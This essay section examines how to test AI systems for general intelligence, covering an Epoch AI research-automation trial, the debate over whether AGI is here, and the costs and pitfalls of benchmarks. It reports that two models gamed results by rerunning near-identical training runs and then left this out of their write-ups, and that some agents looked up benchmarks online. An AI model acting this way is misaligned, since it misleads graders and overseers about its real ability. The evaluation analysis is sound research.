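The models have weaknesses besides poor eyesight. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether a model can carry out a whole research project. Models had to invent a way of training language models that improved on a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared the results with those of a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had not seen. The paper's technique has a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes.

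GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. That figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI accounted for how much the method slowed training and excluded gains made outside the rules. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score well by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A grader who read only the write-ups could have wrongly passed both models.

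Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished, and their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published technique without naming it, so its score reflects memory more than invention. It still did not match the original.

The standard for this test was one successful paper, and we don't know how many human teams with the same budget would have produced nothing. Nearly everyone outside machine learning would score zero. The result is evidence against the claim that these models can replace good researchers, but it is hardly any evidence against the claim that they are as general as an ordinary person.

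More routine work gives a fairer comparison. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its Capabilities Index. That standard is human-centred, but the failure matters to anyone considering a model for the job.

Models may do better at mathematics than at experimental research partly because they can check each step of a proof, while an experiment gives noisy results, and somebody has to judge which ones to believe and what to try next. If this is right, the models' strengths depend on how easily they can check their work as well as on the subject.

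### The claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026, before most of these results, philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that AI systems were already generally intelligent. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they informally define general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues think language models have given us more evidence than we ask of any individual person.

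They attribute much of the resistance to anthropocentric bias. They argue that a language model's lack of a body doesn't rule out intelligence, because we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. They say the same of models' failure to set their own goals, because the Oracle of Delphi, if it had really given accurate answers, would have been intelligent even though it spoke only when asked. They also don't think needing far more examples than a child disqualifies a model, because a chess master who took ten years to learn can be as good as one who took one year.

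Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, objected that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then reject controlling a body, which humans can do, as an anthropocentric requirement. They could answer that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, but the problem isn't limited to bodies. A tester who counts human tasks when models pass them, and calls them biased when models fail, will always find general intelligence. The rule for auxiliary demands is a better guide. A theorem test shouldn't require a body, because a body is irrelevant to proving a theorem, but it is relevant to making coffee in a strange kitchen. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Wozniak's coffee test against Chen and colleagues to show that language alone is not enough.

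The philosopher Tim Maudlin used a look-up table, much as Block did, to argue that behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is intelligent, and that the origin of the behaviour also matters. We trust a quick glance at the fruit in a grocer's shop, but we would look harder if we knew that skilled people had been making imitation fruit. Maudlin thinks this extra scrutiny is good reasoning rather than bias.

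Maudlin is right that, by Bayes' theorem, a pass is weaker evidence of an ability when a system without it would have a good chance of passing. A person who does well on a bar exam has almost certainly learned some law, but a model may have already seen the questions. This was a strong reply to exam results, but it is weaker against proofs that nobody had found before, because a model could not have memorised them. Maudlin told another commenter that output alone could never be enough to show intelligence, which may be true if intelligence means thinking roughly as we do. But someone who wants to know what a system can do next has less reason to care whether it thinks like us.

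Will Conner objected that a generally intelligent system plausibly has to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Conner found Chen and colleagues' answer about the Oracle far too brief. Later evidence supports them on this point better than their own argument did. GPT-6 Astra scored almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness kept its reasoning. The games don't tell the player what the goal is, although the model played them only because somebody had started them.

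The chess master example is a weaker argument. Chollet's measure would rate the player who learned in a year higher, and that player is also more likely to do well at a new game. Kenny Easwaran noted that much also depends on whether humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues mention the view that humans lack it, but set it aside. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that view, so showing them a machine that matches people would not persuade them that it has general intelligence.

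The dispute is partly over how many gaps a system can have and still count as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues, who had scored GPT-5 at 57% a few months earlier, required competence in every domain, while Chen and colleagues required it in almost every task, so both can be right about the same model. In the broader sense of AGI, the best models of late 2026 seem fairly general, although they are unreliable in ways that would get a person dismissed from a job. They learn unfamiliar games, work across most of mathematics and answer nearly all of Kelly's everyday questions.

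### Minds made from human writing

All of these systems learned from human text, and their makers then tuned them to do what people want, so human-centred tests are unlikely to miss them altogether. Some of their mistakes also resemble human ones. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, instead of noticing what had changed, as people do when they know a riddle too well.

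The models' success on human tests is no reason to trust those tests to assess the controller, because training had made the models resemble the people who wrote the questions, as it had with GPT-4.5 and the Turing test. Their failures are a little more informative. If systems trained on our books can still do worse on a picture of mugs than on a page of logic, a system with no exposure to our language or objects might find tasks difficult in an order that nobody would guess. This extrapolates from one family of machines and could be wrong.

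## What the tests cost

If nobody can predict which tasks will be hard for an unfamiliar system, the safest approach is to test it on many kinds of task. This costs money, and some ways of saving it make testers more likely to miss non-human general intelligence.

The six main costs of an evaluation are writing the tasks, keeping them secret, testing people, running the AI systems, scoring the answers and getting an outsider to check the work. All six rise as a test covers more kinds of task. A closer comparison with people raises some of them much more than others.

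| Cost | What a closer comparison with people adds |
|---|---|
| Writing tasks | Writers have to revise or discard tasks that people can't do |
| Secrecy | Little, although anyone who takes the test could leak it |
| Testing people | The whole cost |
| Running AI systems | Little |
| Scoring answers | Somebody has to score people's answers too |
| Outside checks | Checkers also have to examine how testers recruited and instructed people |

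### Writing tasks and keeping them secret

ARC Prize set up a studio and wrote its own software engine to make games that come without instructions. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people tried 414 candidate games, and 135 ended up in the benchmark. Computers did some of the checking. A million random moves were enough to show whether luck could win a level, and they should take about 17 minutes because the engine had to run at 1,000 frames a second or more. About ten people tested each game to find out whether humans could win. This check removed games that people could not finish, even if an unusual system would have been good at them.

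Google DeepMind tried offering prizes for new tests. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 contest covering learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The best two entries for each faculty would win $10,000 apiece, and the best four overall $25,000 apiece. Entrants had a month, and the results were due on 1 June. The contest produced new tests, including the executive functions benchmark that its author describes in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026). But no one appears to have published a profile of an AI system based on the winning entries, and those entries would cover only half of the ten faculties. The prizes also don't pay for human baselines.

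Keeping tests secret means more games have to be written. ARC Prize has made only 25 of its 135 games public. It uses another 55 to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, so it keeps the remaining 55 for its competition. The hidden games also have to differ from the public ones. ARC Prize believes that some models had trained on so many puzzles like its earlier ones that they hardly needed to work out new ones. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used those puzzles' colour code correctly in its reasoning, although the code wasn't in the prompt.

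Hidden tasks are also harder for outside researchers to use. *Schema* (2026), which describes a system for exploring unfamiliar environments, reports results on the public games because ARC Prize does not release the other 110 for general academic use. The controller's engineers couldn't get those games either. ARC Prize doesn't put public-game scores on its official leaderboard, so to be listed there the engineers would have to enter its competition or have ARC Prize run the test.

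### What people cost

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and says it paid each of them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game completed. "ARC-AGI-3" puts the number of people at 486 and the fee at $115 to $140. If each person came once, the fees totalled about $56,000 to $68,000. Bonuses could have added at most about $14,500, since people made 2,893 attempts in total. These figures exclude the cost of staff and the testing centre.

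Testing people on the games is fairly cheap because the games are short. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and the median successful attempt lasted 8.1. People needed about 30 seconds for a puzzle in the first version of ARC and about five minutes for one in the second. As AI systems improve, designers need harder tasks, which tend to take people longer.

Human baselines would cost far more for long tasks. At ARC Prize's hourly rate, paying ten people to spend eight hours each on one task would cost about $6,100, and a benchmark of 100 such tasks would cost over $600,000. Many of the tasks would also need specialists, who charge more. Nobody could buy a human baseline for Epoch AI's unsolved mathematics problems, some of which might take an expert years.

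Broad human comparisons are expensive even with short tasks. Suppose a tester following Google DeepMind's protocol recruits 500 people and gives each person one session for each of the ten faculties. At $115 a session, that costs 500 × 10 × $115 = $575,000, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

The money buys a reasonably precise comparison with the average person. If a system beats a share p of a random sample of n people, the standard error of that share, a measure of how far it is likely to be off by chance, is:

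√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a system that beats half of a sample of 500 people, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the system probably beats between 46% and 54% of the population.

The comparison is much less reliable at the highest scores. Burnell and colleagues give an example profile of a system in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. In a sample of 500, only about five people would score above that level on any one faculty, so two or three unusually good recruits could noticeably shift the threshold. Burnell and colleagues considered a stricter standard, matching the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

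| People | Fees for ten sessions each | Standard error at the median | People expected above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $57,500 | 7.1 points | 0.5 |
| 500 | $575,000 | 2.2 points | 5 |
| 2,000 | $2,300,000 | 1.1 points | 20 |

Halving the standard error requires four times as many people, and a larger sample won't correct a task that measures the wrong thing. The tester could test different people on each faculty, but would still have to pay for 5,000 sessions and could no longer tell how many people do well on all ten.

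### What the machines cost

A benchmark's designers can reuse their human results for years, but they have to pay again to test each new model. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in two harnesses, and the twelve runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each. The total was about $358,500, more than four times what ARC Prize paid its human players. Each run covered 55 games, so the model cost between $315 and $905 per game, compared with about $13 for a person before bonuses.

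Choosing a lower effort setting did not save money. In the standard harness, which deletes Astra's reasoning between moves, the run with no reasoning effort cost the most and the run with maximum effort cost the least, at $26,098, probably because a weaker player makes more moves before it wins or ARC Prize stops it. The provider's harness, which keeps the reasoning, revealed more of Astra's ability, and every run in it cost less than any run in the standard one. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the provider's harness used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that companies charge for).

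Other tests of agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, are cheaper per run, but the costs still add up. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or a little under $2 per run. Costs vary widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used later data from the leaderboard and put the median cost of testing one agent across the set of benchmarks at roughly $800. A single pass through GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant, cost as much as $2,829. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a benchmark of software problems that include images can cost over $2,200.

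These prices encourage testers to run each task only once, even though the same model can succeed on one try and fail on the next. They also encourage spending limits. A version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* from before Astra's release showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. All of Astra's runs would have exceeded that limit. Low cost is desirable in a product, but a spending limit doesn't measure whether an expensive system is generally capable.

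### Scoring and outside checks

Software can score a game automatically, but somebody has to mark an essay or a plan. Testers often save money by using a language model as the judge. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) cites evidence that such judges tend to prefer models similar to themselves. A system that answers in an unfamiliar way could therefore lose marks for its style. According to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), testers can have people mark a small sample of answers and use those marks to correct the judge's. But the correction may not help unusual systems if the sample contains few of their answers.

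The main risk of skipping outside checks is that agents pass tests they should fail. Kapoor and Stroebl used a language model to help read the agents' logs and found that some agents had searched for the benchmark online instead of doing the task. Ndzomga cites a review that found serious flaws in seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks. In some, an agent could pass without the ability being tested, and in others the grader gave credit for wrong results.

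### What general measures save

General measures avoid the human baseline, but they need a large sample of environments because each one contributes little to the score. Legg and Veness's longest trials used 10,000 programs with 100,000 rounds each, or about a billion rounds for one score. This was practical because their agents were simple, but a system that cost a tenth of a cent per round would cost $1 million to score.

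Legg and Veness sorted programs into groups and sampled more from the groups where an agent's results varied most, which made their test about four times as efficient. Sampling also meant they didn't have to calculate complexity. The older C-test had to run over two trillion programs to grade a sequence of only 15 symbols.

Running fewer rounds would be even cheaper, but it would penalise slow learners such as MC-AIXI, the strongest agent in the long trials. MC-AIXI also ran too slowly to be tested on the full sample, so the most capable agent could get the least reliable score. A tester with less money might not have discovered that it was the best.

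People could hardly take such a test. In the trial against Q-learning, they were expected to make 350 moves in about 20 minutes. At that pace, 100,000 rounds in a single environment would take about 95 hours.

### Asking fewer questions

Testers can save much more by leaving out questions whose answers they can predict. The usual tool for this is item response theory, a statistical model of how a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty affect the chance of a correct answer. The simple version in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) applies the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks, with the same slope for every question.

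A question gives the most information about a test-taker's ability when they have an even chance of getting it right. If p is the chance of a correct answer and the slope is 1, that information is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.01 when p is 99%. One well-matched question therefore provides about as much information as 25 very easy ones.

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one for medical knowledge. The test starts with a random question and updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer. It then picks the unused question that would provide the most information at that ability level. A tester can stop after a set number of questions or once the estimate's standard error is small enough. *Knowing When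 to Stop* (2026) reports that one such method cut the number of questions by up to 90%.

Evaluators can also choose a small, fixed set of questions in advance. In their survey of 119 papers, Ling and colleagues report that on some widely used benchmarks, fewer than 20% of the questions are enough to nearly reproduce the full results. They warn that no single percentage is safe for every benchmark.

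Agent benchmarks already contain fewer tasks, so there is less to cut. Ndzomga suggests keeping only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and would save about $447 per agent across the six benchmarks with cost data. The rankings still closely matched those from the full benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.94 and a minimum of 0.87.

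Exact scores were harder to predict than rankings when the harness was unfamiliar. With the best task-selection method for each benchmark, shortened tests explained on average about 65% of the variation in full scores, compared with 90% when the data included other agents with the same harness. Ndzomga therefore recommends reporting rankings from a shortened test instead of scores. Five to ten agents must also take the full test before anyone knows which tasks to keep.

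### How short tests miss unusual systems

All these methods use the results of previously tested systems to choose questions or interpret answers. Suppose earlier agents usually failed 30 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, usually passed another 30, and had mixed results on the remaining 40. An ordinary new agent and an unusual one then take the test.

| Tasks solved | Ordinary agent | Unusual agent |
|---|---|---|
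| 30 that most earlier agents failed | 2 | 30 |
| 40 with mixed results | 20 | 10 |
| 30 that most earlier agents passed | 28 | 15 |
| **Score on all 100** | **50%** | **55%** |
| **Score on the 40 with mixed results** | **50%** | **25%** |

The unusual agent wins on the full test but loses badly on the shortened one, which leaves out every task that no other agent could do. Ndzomga has a good reason for dropping very hard tasks, because tasks that every agent fails add noise and don't help rank the agents. But that reason no longer applies once an agent can solve them.

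Adaptive tests can give inaccurate results even if the hard questions are still available. In a simplified test with nine levels of difficulty, a test-taker starts at level 5, moves up a level after a right answer and moves down after a wrong one. A system that can solve only levels 1 to 4 will soon alternate between levels 4 and 5. A system that can solve only levels 6 to 9 will fail every level from 5 down to 1. Each would solve four of the nine levels on the full test. If the test started at level 6, the second system would finish at the top, which would also be inaccurate.

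Zhang and colleagues measured how much such methods depend on familiar systems. They tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models, and estimated a new model's score from only 50 questions. In one experiment, they picked the new models at random from the whole group. In another, the methods learned only from the weakest half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30%.

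| Method | Average error, familiar range (percentage points) | Average error, stronger models (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random selections | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Random sample with a statistical correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression was the most accurate method in the familiar range, but its error more than quadrupled for stronger models. A plain random sample was just as accurate for stronger models because it doesn't use earlier models' results. The corrected sample, which adjusts for whether its questions seem easier or harder than the rest, did best on the stronger models, but its errors still tended to be larger for models with less familiar patterns of answers.

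These errors can go in either direction, so the experiment doesn't show that shortened tests underrate strong models in particular. It also covers only the kinds of model that people already test on these benchmarks. A system as strange as the controller would probably be harder to predict.

Skipping whole benchmarks carries a similar risk. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes an experiment that hid half of each model's benchmark scores and predicted them from the remaining data. The typical error was below 15% for 74 of 84 models, which is good enough for many purposes. The other ten were harder to predict, and a tester who had skipped the benchmarks would have had no full scores to reveal the mistake. "EarlyEval" describes stopping an agent's run once its outcome looks predictable. A system that works in an unfamiliar order could look as if it were failing and be stopped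 too soon.

Testers can guard against much of this with little extra work by adding a few random questions from every level. If the statistical model gives a system a 95% chance on each of ten easy questions and it gets only three right, the odds of that happening by luck are about one in 12 million, assuming the questions are independent. The model clearly doesn't fit the system, so the tester should run the full test. Random questions also help with new benchmarks, which may not yet have the earlier results that adaptive tests usually need.

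### Dividing a fixed budget

Testing 500 people on ten faculties would cost $575,000, which could instead pay for several other tests. The table compares plans for ten and 40 kinds of task at the same $115 per session.

| Kinds of task | People for each | Fees | Standard error at the median | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | $575,000 | 2.2 points | $0 |
| 40 | 125 | $575,000 | 4.5 points | $0 |
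| 40 | 20 | $92,000 | 11.2 points | $483,000 |
| 40 | 0 | $0 | No comparison | $575,000 |

The two plans that spend the whole budget on people could not run, because they would leave no money for tasks or machines. With 20 people for each kind of task, the tester could spend $10,000 on writing the tasks for each of the 40 kinds, the same amount as one of Google DeepMind's smaller prizes. That would leave $83,000, enough for four runs at the price of Astra's cheapest run or one at the price of its most expensive. The $83,000 would also have to cover scoring and outside checks.

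The best plan depends on what the tester wants to claim. A company that says its system beats 99% of people at everything needs a large human sample, probably more than 500. A regulator looking for unfamiliar general intelligence gains little from knowing whether a system is at the 46th or the 54th percentile. Twenty people are enough to show roughly whether people find a task easy, and the money saved could pay for thirty more kinds of task on which an unusual system might do well.

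Testing no people would save another $92,000, but nobody could say how a system's score compares with a person's. That rough comparison is probably worth the money to a regulator. The regulator could save money more safely by giving most systems a short test with some random questions, and keeping enough money in reserve to run the full test on any system whose answers don't fit the usual pattern.
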